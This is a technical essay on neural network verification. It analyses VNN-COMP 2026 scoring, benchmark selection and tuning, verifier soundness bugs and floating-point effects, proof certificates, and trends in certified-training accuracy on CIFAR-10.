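α,β-CROWN settled every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it did not settle, 205 are in seven other benchmarks, which together have fewer instances than safeNLP alone. A new method could therefore settle a large share of the remaining instances and barely change the total.

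VNN-COMP corrects for differences in benchmark size by weighting every benchmark equally. safeNLP contributes at most 100 of the 2,400 available points, about 4%, so no team can win by mastering it alone. But equal weighting also distorts the total score, because more than half of the maximum comes from the 13 benchmarks that α,β-CROWN has exhausted. These benchmarks still distinguish weaker verifiers from one another, but they can't show further improvement by the best verifier.

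Equal weighting also does not separate proofs from counterexamples. On the traffic-sign benchmark, no verifier proved any property, and α,β-CROWN scored 100 for its 36 counterexamples.

Because scores are relative to the best verifier, α,β-CROWN earned 100 on the Challenging Certified Training benchmark after settling only 38 of 60 instances. If every verifier had settled half as many instances on every benchmark, with no wrong answers, all the scores would have stayed the same. α,β-CROWN's 2,344 points therefore can't be compared with its total from an earlier year.

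### A deliberately simple verifier

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the organisers, entered a verifier called SuperSimple to find out how much basic methods can do. It begins with projected gradient descent, a standard search that repeatedly nudges the input toward a violation of the property while keeping it within the allowed set. If this finds no counterexample, SuperSimple computes linear bounds and tunes their slopes. If the bounds don't prove the property, it returns "unknown" rather than splitting the problem into smaller ones.

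SuperSimple settled 1,551 instances on a server without a GPU, almost half as many as α,β-CROWN. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007) but only 27% as many proofs (544). On safeNLP, it found all 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found.

The competition's counterexamples therefore depend mostly on a search method that is easy to run. Proofs are a better sign of what verification research has added, and α,β-CROWN produced 1,438 more of them than SuperSimple. But SuperSimple had less suitable hardware and settled nothing on several benchmarks, so better mathematics does not explain the whole difference.

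SuperSimple settled 46% of the instances but earned 28% of the available points, because the benchmarks were weighted equally and more than half of its answers came from safeNLP.

Kaulen also intended SuperSimple to expose benchmarks that have become too easy. By that standard, the malware benchmark is too easy, since SuperSimple settled 149 of its 150 instances. It also came close to α,β-CROWN on CORA, where it settled 147 instances and α,β-CROWN settled 152, but 126 of SuperSimple's 147 answers were counterexamples. It did not prove any properties on the two benchmarks of mid-sized image classifiers.

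### How proposers choose the instances

SuperSimple failed on those two benchmarks partly because of how they were designed. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both and removed the instances that CROWN, the basic form of linear bound propagation, could already prove. It filtered the vision-transformer benchmark in a similar way. A percentage on such a benchmark covers only the harder instances, so it understates how often the verifier would succeed on ordinary images.

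Challenging Certified Training shows how large this effect can be. Kaulen took six image classifiers, trained by methods that make robustness easier to prove, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 instances (5%). Kaulen then grouped the instances by running time and drew ten for each network: two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 22 of these 60 instances (37%). The networks and the verifier were essentially the same both times, although the competition's time limit was shorter, averaging six minutes.

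Proposers can also make proofs more common through the instances they choose. For the power-grid benchmark, they adjusted the size of the disturbance and the permitted error by checking whether a simple search could easily find a violation. They kept 69 instances where it could not, and α,β-CROWN proved 62 of them.

Some proposers simplify the networks themselves. One benchmark concerns learned database indexes, which predict where a record is stored. The original design is a tree of networks in which the first network's output determines which one runs next. Few verifiers can handle this switching, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. The vision transformers likewise have only two or three layers. These changes are reasonable for a competition, but a benchmark's name can give the impression that verifiers work on the original system when they were tested only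 on a simplified version.

Brix and colleagues advise proposers to avoid problems that nobody can solve and problems that everybody can. This produces informative rankings, but proposers who follow the advice make benchmarks harder as verifiers improve, so the share of instances solved could stay level through years of progress.

VNN-COMP also invites outsiders to propose benchmarks, but the teams that vote on them have an interest in the result because a team gains nothing from a benchmark that its verifier can't read. The 2026 vote kept only six of the 30 benchmarks out of the regular track, so the choice of what to propose probably matters more than the vote.

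### Tuning

Many of the best verifiers combine several methods, each with its own settings. Brix and colleagues found that some teams tune these settings for each network as well as each benchmark. The results therefore show how well a verifier performs when its developers have studied the problem. An engineer who runs the same verifier on a new network without this tuning may get much worse results.

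Tuning also undermines the obvious way to measure progress, which is to run new verifiers on old benchmarks. A verifier tuned for this year's problems may perform poorly on those from three years ago even if its methods are better.

NeuralSAT is a partial exception because its team does not tune it. The 2026 report also lists the same version of its code as the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. If the listings are correct, it fell because the competition changed. Vibecheck entered, PyRAT moved from an ordinary server to one with a GPU, and the organisers tightened their checks on counterexamples, which may have contributed to NeuralSAT's penalties. Even when a tool's code stays the same, a change in its rank does not show how much the other tools improved.

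### Harder questions about the same function

Relusplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, can make old benchmarks difficult again. It rewrites a network by turning neurons whose state is known into undecided ones, which makes a property harder to prove without changing the network's output for any input.

A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose a neuron's sum v always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always active and outputs exactly v, so a verifier loses nothing. But for any constant c,

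v = ReLU(v − c) − ReLU(c − v) + c.

With c = 2, two new neurons replace the old one, and both change state in the middle of the range. A verifier must now bound each one with straight lines. If the lower line has a slope of 1/2, the verifier's upper bound on the combined output rises from v to v + 0.5. Repeated across many neurons, this slack forces the verifier to split the problem more often.

The 2026 benchmark has 120 instances, some original and some rewritten, drawn from ACAS Xu and three older image benchmarks. It separated the mid-ranked tools well. NeuralSAT and ACT settled 90% of the instances, PyRAT 78% and Bright 68%. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them.

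Rewritten networks are useful for testing a verifier, but a proof that is harder to find for a rewritten network is not necessarily more valuable, because it establishes the same fact about the same function as a proof about the original. A team that doubled its score on such instances would have a stronger verifier but would not have proved anything new about how any network behaves.

### Do verifiers complement one another?

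A ranking also doesn't show whether two verifiers solve the same instances. If each solves 60 of 100, together they might solve between 60 and 100. König examined this overlap in a thesis chapter, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, using two measures. A verifier's marginal contribution is the number of instances that only it solves. Its Shapley value is the number of solved instances it adds to the group, averaged over every order in which the verifiers could join, so two verifiers that solve the same instances share the credit.

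By these measures, the leading verifiers complemented one another strongly, and none was consistently best. König found the same pattern in the 2022 competition results. The verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not. An engineer would therefore do better running several verifiers than running only the winner, and the winner's total would understate what the field could prove.

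There is much less to gain from combining verifiers in 2026. α,β-CROWN missed 209 instances, so adding all 12 other verifiers could raise its total by at most 7%. More than a third of those 209 are in the vision-transformer benchmark, where ACT reported proofs for every instance. α,β-CROWN's strong results may be partly because it already contains several methods, including a separate solver for smaller networks. Combining verifiers may still help considerably among the other entrants and on problems outside the competition.

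### An AI-written verifier in second place

Vibecheck came within 3% of α,β-CROWN's score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8.

The same laboratory also develops nnenum, which has competed since 2020 and came eleventh in 2026. The two programs are not strictly comparable, since nnenum runs without a GPU and supports fewer kinds of network. Even so, the laboratory produced a far more capable competitor in two months of work with an AI than its established tool.

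This does not show that an AI could have done the job alone, since Bak is a general chair of the competition and has worked on verification for years. Vibecheck also relies largely on known techniques, including the slope tuning from α-CROWN, although its developers think its method for branch and bound on a GPU may be new. The tool did little to extend the range of problems that verifiers can settle. Tiny ImageNet was the only regular-track benchmark on which it settled more instances than α,β-CROWN, and it settled only one more.

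A high place in the competition is now a weaker milestone. Building a verifier that can handle 24 different benchmarks used to require a large engineering effort, so a good result was evidence of a strong team and sustained work. Two specialists with a coding agent can now reach 97% of the leader's score in a summer, a target for which a programme might once have planned several years. The competition suits such agents unusually well because its public examples, common format and automatic marking let an agent write code, test it and try again with little human help.

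Advocates of provable safety can reasonably welcome this. A proof is worth the same whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier, if the verifier is sound. If good verifiers become easy to write, researchers can spend more time on new properties and on networks that current methods can't handle. A sceptic can reply that Vibecheck succeeded at the part of the work that others had already specified. Someone still had to choose the networks, write the properties and decide what would count as a correct answer.

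Instances that no verifier has settled are now safer targets for a funder, because a team can settle them only by improving on existing programs, whether or not it uses AI.

### Benchmarks that stay fixed

The organisers have known for years that their results do not measure progress over time. They kept one image benchmark from 2020 as an unscored extra in 2021 and 2022, but verifiers soon solved nearly all of it, so it could no longer show improvement. Brix and colleagues then proposed choosing one difficult and representative benchmark each year and scoring it again in later competitions, possibly with tighter limits on tuning. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still listed scored benchmarks for tracking progress as a future idea.

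Such a benchmark would need enough unsolved instances to last several years. The organisers would have to keep the time limits and hardware constant and count proofs separately. Each year they would have to draw new instances from the same source, so that teams could not tune to the old ones. They could also rerun an unchanged verifier each year. If its results rose or fell, the new instances would be easier or harder, and the organisers could correct for that.

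Part of this is already practical. The organisers published their evaluation platform in 2026, so other researchers can run old and new verifiers on the same machine. Challenging Certified Training would be a natural candidate for the fixed benchmark, since α,β-CROWN left more than a third of it unsettled and Kaulen's procedure can generate further instances. It would need more than its current 60 instances, because a verifier that settles three more than last year gains five percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

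## Can a verified result be wrong?

Verifiers are large programs, and several of the best have reported false properties as proved. Such errors are hard to detect. Anyone can expose a wrong "sat" by running the network on the supposed counterexample, but to expose a wrong "unsat", someone has to find the counterexample that the verifier missed, and on the hardest instances perhaps no tool can.

Verified results have already been wrong on VNN-COMP's vision-transformer benchmark. In 2023 Marabou, the successor to the program that Katz and colleagues ran on ACAS Xu, answered "unsat" on every instance. No other participant found a counterexample, partly because the benchmark's proposers had removed the instances for which they could find one. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the answers later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an external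 solver.

Nobody has refuted any of the 200 "unsat" answers ACT gave on the same benchmark in 2026, so they may all be correct. But the benchmark's proposers warn that their filtering makes it poorly suited to exposing unsound verifiers.

### Planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues created test cases with known answers by training networks to contain counterexamples. They trained 26 small classifiers on random data with 10 to 75 numbers per input. For each network, they took ten inputs and chose a random point near a corner of the box around each one. They trained the network to misclassify these points while classifying the rest of each box correctly.

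The training had to balance these two conflicting aims. A large error at the planted point would be easy to find, so the training gave no further reward once the wrong class led by 0.01. To correct errors elsewhere in the box, a search program looked for other misclassified points and the network trained on them. Correcting new points tended to undo earlier corrections, so the network also trained on points from the last 300 rounds.

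The planted errors were very close to correctly classified inputs. On two networks Zhou and colleagues measured, changing each input number by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore the right answer, whereas the boxes extended 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction.

They then attacked every planted point with strong search methods, including one that made 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded the counterexamples these methods found, leaving 206 of the 260 they had planted. Each network also has ten ordinary inputs, so that developers cannot assume every "unsat" is wrong.

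Three verifiers reported proofs for properties with a planted counterexample:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| Marabou (2023 version) | tanh activation | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou (2023 version) | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for splitting on neurons. When they split the input box instead, α,β-CROWN gave 7 false proofs and NeuralSAT gave 4.

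Both verifiers got these wrong because they compute bounds with the same software library, auto_LiRPA, which mishandled some average-pooling layers. Such a layer slides a small window across an image and outputs the average inside it. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it silently produced wrong bounds for networks where the window moves by a different amount. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but the exact cause is unknown.

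Agreement between verifiers is weak evidence when they share code. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all use auto_LiRPA. VNN-COMP's early rule settled disagreements by majority vote, so if a bug in auto_LiRPA had made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrong, they could have outvoted a verifier that was right.

No verifier gave a false proof on the plain fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, which account for 137 of the 206 planted counterexamples. All the bugs were in less common layer types. A verifier's good record on standard networks is therefore weak evidence that it handles newly supported layer types correctly.

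Giving no false proofs on the benchmark is limited evidence that a verifier is sound. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but neither could read the vision transformers. A verifier also avoids false proofs when it runs out of time, and PyRAT proved only a quarter of the ordinary instances on the simplest convolutional networks within the 100-second limit.

VNN-COMP now includes a benchmark built on the same idea, with 60 instances. In the 2026 results, five verifiers each proved 14 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 others. SuperSimple found none, although it finds them well on many other regular-track benchmarks. The benchmark is designed to make simple searches like SuperSimple's fail, so a verifier probably needs branch and bound to find most of the planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN also had one incorrect answer and NeuralSAT had eight, but the published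 table does not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples.

### Answers known by construction

Another VNN-COMP benchmark, SAT ReLU, takes its known answers from logic formulas. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. His construction is much the same as the one used to prove that verification is NP-complete.

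Each network has two outputs. When all the inputs are 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 only if they satisfy every clause. The second is positive whenever some input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) could detect such an input, because between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. A counterexample must bring the first output to at least 1 while keeping the second at 0 or below, which excludes fractional inputs, so one exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

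In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly. CORA made one error, SuperSimple made 14, and Agate made 42. Agate's developer told Ladner and colleagues that a last-minute bug had corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out, so a high error count doesn't necessarily mean false proofs.

A perfect score on SAT ReLU is good evidence about how a verifier handles fully connected layers and ReLUs. The benchmark's networks contain nothing else, so it could not have exposed the average-pooling bug.

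### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

A verifier with no bugs can still produce a proof that fails for the network people use. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (0.004 + 0.004) + 1 gives 1.01, but 0.004 + (0.004 + 1) gives 1.00. The order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

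In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the exact mathematical function, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed network. To test for practical soundness, they altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. The altered networks classified 98% of test images correctly in some computing environments and 0.1% in others. One of them switched between the two when the same GPU processed ten images at a time instead of one.

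Szász and his co-authors ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on four types of altered network. A configuration passed if it certified none of the first 100 test images. All ten failed on the network that was sensitive to precision. Of the three networks that were sensitive to the order of operations, all ten failed on the hardest and all ten passed on the easiest. Four passed on the middle one, which the researchers attribute to luck.

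This result applies to networks built to mislead a verifier by someone who controls the weights and has some knowledge of where the network will run. It does not show that proofs about ordinary networks fail in practice. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, although some possible orders of addition would make it do so. The danger is greatest for a user who receives a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a proof to rule out hidden behaviour.

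The paper identifies a case where a practically sound verifier is feasible, though it doesn't offer one. If the deployed network always performs its operations in the same known order, bound propagation can follow that order and use the same precision and rounding. The guarantee then covers only that deployment environment.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, both measured the effect on ordinary networks and proposed a remedy. The method he studied proves robustness without any splitting. Let m be the lead of the winning class over a rival at a given input, and let L be a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much that lead can change per unit of distance. No input within distance ε can then reverse the result if

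m > L × ε.

For example, with m = 0.50, L = 1.5 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 0.45, so the proof succeeds with 0.05 to spare.

Murray found that the method does not always leave enough room for rounding errors, even though L usually overstates the network's sensitivity. He tested an existing program that computed in exact fractions and whose code had been formally verified. On all three image classifiers, he found certified inputs with a differently classified input nearby, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, he searched among ordinary digital images and found no failures.

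Murray altered the digit classifier's weights so that rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude, while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, he found a differently classified image within the certified radius, so those certificates were false. For an altered classifier of small colour photographs, 7.9% of the certificates were false. The true numbers may be higher, since the search could have missed some false certificates.

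His remedy is to add a second term to the test:

m > L × ε + d,

where d limits how much rounding can affect the comparison anywhere within distance ε. In the example above, a d of 0.06 would be enough to withhold the certificate. The new method rejected every certificate that he had refuted. It took milliseconds per input and lost few certificates except on the colour photographs, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss.

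Practical soundness is therefore computationally feasible for some networks. Murray's program handles only fully connected ReLU networks and relies on the hardware rounding the result of each operation to the nearest available number. He proved the underlying theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the program itself is unverified Python code.

VNN-COMP gives no credit for this stronger guarantee. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU. In 2026 they entered it on a GPU server, where it can run faster, but their description doesn't include the same guarantee for GPUs.

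### When does a counterexample count?

Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. While preparing the 2025 report, the VNN-COMP organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, as Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants. They therefore published two sets of results. In the first, a counterexample had to violate the property exactly when the organisers ran it. In the second, it could miss by up to one millionth. Only fifth and sixth place changed:

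| Verifier | No tolerance | Tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | 796.4 (fifth) | 697.3 (sixth) |
| nnenum | 740.3 (sixth) | 740.8 (fifth) |

The official places came from the exact version.

A single benchmark seems to explain the swap. It has 200 instances, with images from 100 classes. In Kaulen and colleagues' exact results, NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219, so at least 19 instances earned points for both a proof and a counterexample.

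With the tolerance, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's answers as incorrect. If all 19 were on this benchmark, NNV's points there would have fallen to 171 × 10 − 19 × 150 = −1,140 and its score from 100 to 0, which nearly matches the 99-point fall in its total.

Some of NNV's 190 answers may not have been proofs. For larger networks, NNV has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, though it is unclear from the report whether NNV used it here. In 2026, on new instances from the same source, NNV reported 93 proofs.

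The overlap was much larger on the sentence-classification benchmark safeNLP. SobolBox, which estimates a network's range by sampling, received credit for 795 "unsat" answers, while α,β-CROWN received credit for 647 counterexamples. The benchmark had only 1,080 instances, so at least 362 counted as both proved and refuted. Across the regular track, SobolBox had 55 incorrect answers without the tolerance and 437 with it. The choice of rule therefore changed whether hundreds of "proofs" counted as correct, although the two rankings look almost the same.

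Counterexamples can be checked exactly or with a tolerance, and neither rule is obviously correct. An exact check can reject a genuine counterexample because the organisers' computer rounds differently from the verifier's. A tolerance can make a true property look false. Suppose a network computes y = 2x for x between 0 and 0.5, and the property is that y stays below 1.00001. This is true, because y never exceeds 1. But if the checker allows x to exceed its limit by 0.00001, it will accept x = 0.50001, which gives y = 1.00002, as a counterexample.

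In 2026 the organisers adopted a compromise that treats inputs and outputs differently. The input must lie exactly within the stated set, so the checker would now reject x = 0.50001. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns points and takes precedence over any rival tool's "unsat" answer.

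If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but doesn't invalidate another verifier's proof. In the example, x = 0.5 gives y = 1, which falls short by 0.00001. A verifier that submitted this counterexample would get 10 points for claiming to refute a true property, and a rival that proved the property would also keep its 10 points.

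Such double credit is now rare. In one extended-track benchmark of 50 instances about a car's cruise control, α,β-CROWN was credited with 34 proofs, and PyRAT and Vibecheck with 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance earned points both ways, presumably through the output tolerance. The regular-track totals show no such overlap, though totals alone can miss it.

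The new rule makes the decision reproducible, but the reference run remains inexact. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary could still pass or fail depending on the run's numerical details.

### Proof certificates

Better checks on counterexamples help only when somebody finds a counterexample. To let others test an "unsat" answer directly, a verifier can produce a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a separate program can check. The checker does not need to repeat the verifier's search, so it can be much simpler than the verifier, and less code has to be correct.

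The network z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) shows what such a record contains. A verifier can prove z ≤ 0.6 for all x from −1 to 1 by splitting the range at x = 0. Write b for the output of the second neuron. Whatever its state, b ≥ 0 and b ≥ 2x − 1. The certificate then needs one entry for each half:

- For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron outputs 0, so z = −b. Use b ≥ 0 once, which gives z ≤ 0.
- For x from 0 to 1, the first neuron outputs x, so z = x − b. Add half of b ≥ 0 to half of b ≥ 2x − 1, which gives b ≥ x − 0.5 and therefore z ≤ 0.5.

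The checker confirms that the two halves cover the whole range, that each inequality follows from the network, and that the additions are right. It does not have to find the split or the multipliers (1 in the first half, ½ and ½ in the second), which is the computationally demanding part of verification.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them with non-negative multipliers produces a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. In each branch, the verifier assumes that a counterexample exists and looks for such a contradiction. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates based on these multipliers to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). They reported that proof production succeeded in almost all cases on ACAS Xu networks and added little to the verifier's running time.

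Checking requires more computing resources as the number of branches grows. Katz and colleagues' program needed 1.5 million splits on its first ACAS Xu property. Each split adds a branch, so certificates for that property would have at least 1.5 million entries. If each entry stored just one eight-byte number for each of the 300 ReLUs, the certificates would take about 3.6 gigabytes. Modern verifiers need far fewer splits on this property, but hard instances can still produce very large trees.

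A verifier can save space by recording only the splits and leaving the checker to recompute the bounds in each branch. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer do this in *Generating and checking DNN verification proofs*. Their certificate is a tree of neuron states, which verifiers that use different methods can all produce. The checker has more work to do, and its more complicated code needs its own proof of correctness.

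Rounding is another problem. A verifier usually computes its multipliers in floating-point arithmetic, so the contradiction may not hold in exact arithmetic if the margin is very small. A checker can avoid adding its own errors by using exact fractions, but these are slow. When Murray computed how strongly each layer can amplify a change, exact fractions were too slow for larger networks, and floating-point arithmetic with a strict limit on the accumulated error was orders of magnitude faster.

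Certificates also don't remove every source of error. The checker must interpret the network file correctly, and one that used auto_LiRPA's old treatment of average pooling would have accepted the same false proofs. A checker that models the network in exact arithmetic also doesn't close the gap between theoretical and practical soundness.

Conventional software verification has more experience with checking answers. In SV-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify software, verifiers submit a witness with their answers, and separate programs called validators try to confirm the witness. If the verifier reports a bug, the witness describes a path through the program that leads to it, and if the verifier reports that the program is correct, the witness supplies facts that help prove it.

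Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and repeatedly adds 2, and the property is that x never equals 7. A useful witness is the fact that x is always even. The validator checks that x is even at the start, that adding 2 keeps it even, and that 7 is odd. Finding such a fact is often the hard part. Unlike a full certificate, a witness may leave much of the proof to the validator, which is often a full verifier and may have bugs too. The validator may also run out of time before it confirms a correct answer.

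SV-COMP's test programs generally come with a known correct answer, a second safeguard that VNN-COMP mostly lacks. SV-COMP also deducts twice as many points when a tool wrongly declares a program correct as when it reports a bug that does not exist. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for either kind of error, although a false proof is much harder for rivals to expose.

The VNN-COMP organisers listed mandatory certificates for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. One obstacle, as Zhou and colleagues point out, is that existing certificate methods are built for particular verifiers and can't test most others. Before then, a funder could set a milestone that counts only proofs an independent checker accepts. Scores would probably fall at first, because the checker has to support every type of layer in the networks. But SobolBox's sampled answers would no longer count as proofs,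 and a new verifier could not gain points for an "unsat" answer just because its rivals had failed to refute it.

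## What does a certified radius tell us?

A certified radius guarantees that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within that distance of a given image, but that answer can be wrong. Certified accuracy doesn't count mislabeled images as successes, but identifying them requires correct labels, which nobody has for the images a deployed system receives. Each new image also needs its own proof, and certified accuracy only estimates how often that proof would succeed.

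The meaning of a radius depends on how researchers measure distance. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single value, so a radius of 2/255 lets every value change at once by up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

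Certificates also differ in strength. A deterministic certificate, such as a verifier's "unsat" result, is guaranteed to hold if the verifier is sound, barring rounding errors. A probabilistic certificate has a small, known chance of being false. Randomized smoothing, the main method for producing probabilistic certificates, also replaces the original classifier with a modified one.

### Training networks that verifiers can handle

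Networks that were not trained for verification are hard to verify, even when they resist attack well. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images found by an attack. Their network classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It labelled 88.67% of the test images correctly, and 72.41% under a strong suite of attacks with radius 2/255. Yet α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are weak evidence, since a network with a certified accuracy of 25% would give the same result about 6% of the time. But the result was the same for all five adversarially trained networks in the study.

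Certified training addresses this by using a verifier's bounds during training. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. For robustness, researchers would like to reduce the worst loss anywhere in the box around each training image, but computing it exactly is as hard as verification. An attack may underestimate this loss because it can miss the worst input, while bound propagation gives an upper limit that may be far too high.

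Early certified training minimised only the upper limit. The resulting networks were easy to verify but classified ordinary images poorly. Cohen and colleagues cite one such method whose networks had many weights equal to zero.

Newer methods combine the two estimates. A leading one, MTL-IBP, minimises

w × (upper limit on the loss) + (1 − w) × (loss under attack),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If the upper limit is 20, the loss under attack is 0.4 and w is 0.01, the total is 0.2 + 0.396 = 0.596, so even a very small weight gives the limit real influence. When Melis and colleagues lowered the weight in their own, similar method, standard accuracy (the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly) rose. Certified accuracy rose too at first, and then fell sharply once the verifier could no longer handle the networks.

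Most of these methods compute the upper limit with plain intervals, the crudest form of bound propagation. Tighter bounds give worse results in training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the loose bounds changing more gradually as the weights change, which makes them easier to minimise. The looseness does little harm later, because researchers certify the finished network with a much stronger verifier.

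### Gains at 2/255, little change at 8/255

The table shows published results on CIFAR-10 for networks with ReLU activations. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compiled the figures up to 2025 in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Melis and colleagues report the figures for De Palma's CC-Dist method and their own AD-CERT. The last row describes two networks from which Kaulen drew instances for VNN-COMP's Challenging Certified Training benchmark, as Ladner and colleagues report.

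| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | 71.52% | 53.97% | 46.29% | 33.38% |
| Improved interval training (2021) | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| SABR (2023) | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| MTL-IBP (2024) | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned (2025) | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
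| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP, VNN-COMP networks (2026) | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% |

Standard and certified accuracy at 2/255 have both risen by about 12 percentage points since 2020. Certified accuracy at 8/255 has risen by 0.87 points since 2021, or 87 of the 10,000 test images. Standard accuracy at 8/255 has improved, but the best network in the table still mislabels 43% of unaltered photographs. The adversarially trained network that Melis and colleagues used at this radius mislabels 26%, but nobody has certified it.

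SortNet, a different kind of network that limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change, does better at the larger radius, with a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255. At 2/255 it reaches only 56.94%, well below the best ReLU networks.

Part of the progress at 2/255 came from better tuning of training settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos ran an automated search over 300 configurations for each method and benchmark. With the new settings, CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, reached 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 64.54% for their best MTL-IBP network. That closes about two thirds of the original gap, although they also used later training refinements and a strong verifier. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, SABR's certified accuracy rose from the originally published 20.46% to 28.86%. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain interval training, which dates from 2019, reached 35.35%,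 within half a point of the best ReLU network.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos's larger complaint is that researchers compare methods by a single configuration. Every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so a paper can report a record in one by giving up some of the other. They therefore compare each method's Pareto front, the set of configurations in which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. By this comparison, no method is best in every case. At a radius of 2/255, SABR is generally better for high standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP is slightly better for the highest certified accuracy.

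The published figures are probably also too high. Many researchers tune their settings on the same test images they use for their reported results. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned on separate images at 2/255, every method's front was worse. A funder using certified accuracy as a milestone should therefore hold back the test images until the end and also set a minimum for standard accuracy.

### The network or the verifier?

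Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, because a timeout counts against the network even if it is robust. *LiST* (2026) states the general relation:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The true robust accuracy of Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT network at 2/255 therefore lies between its certified accuracy, 65.08%, and its accuracy under attack, 68.39%. For the adversarially trained network that served as its teacher, the range is about 0 to 72.41%. The teacher could be the more robust of the two despite its near-zero certified accuracy.

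The networks from Challenging Certified Training show the same problem in a closer comparison. Two of them are standard and wider versions of the same design, both trained for a radius of 2/255. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on them.

| Network | Standard | Certified | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

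The wider network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but the ranges for their true robustness overlap, so the wider network could be more robust. Correctly labelled images for which the verifier found counterexamples made up about 10.9% of all test images for the standard network and 10.8% for the wider one. If both networks are robust on the same share of the images where the verifier timed out, the wider one is more robust overall when that share exceeds 74%, but the actual share is unknown.

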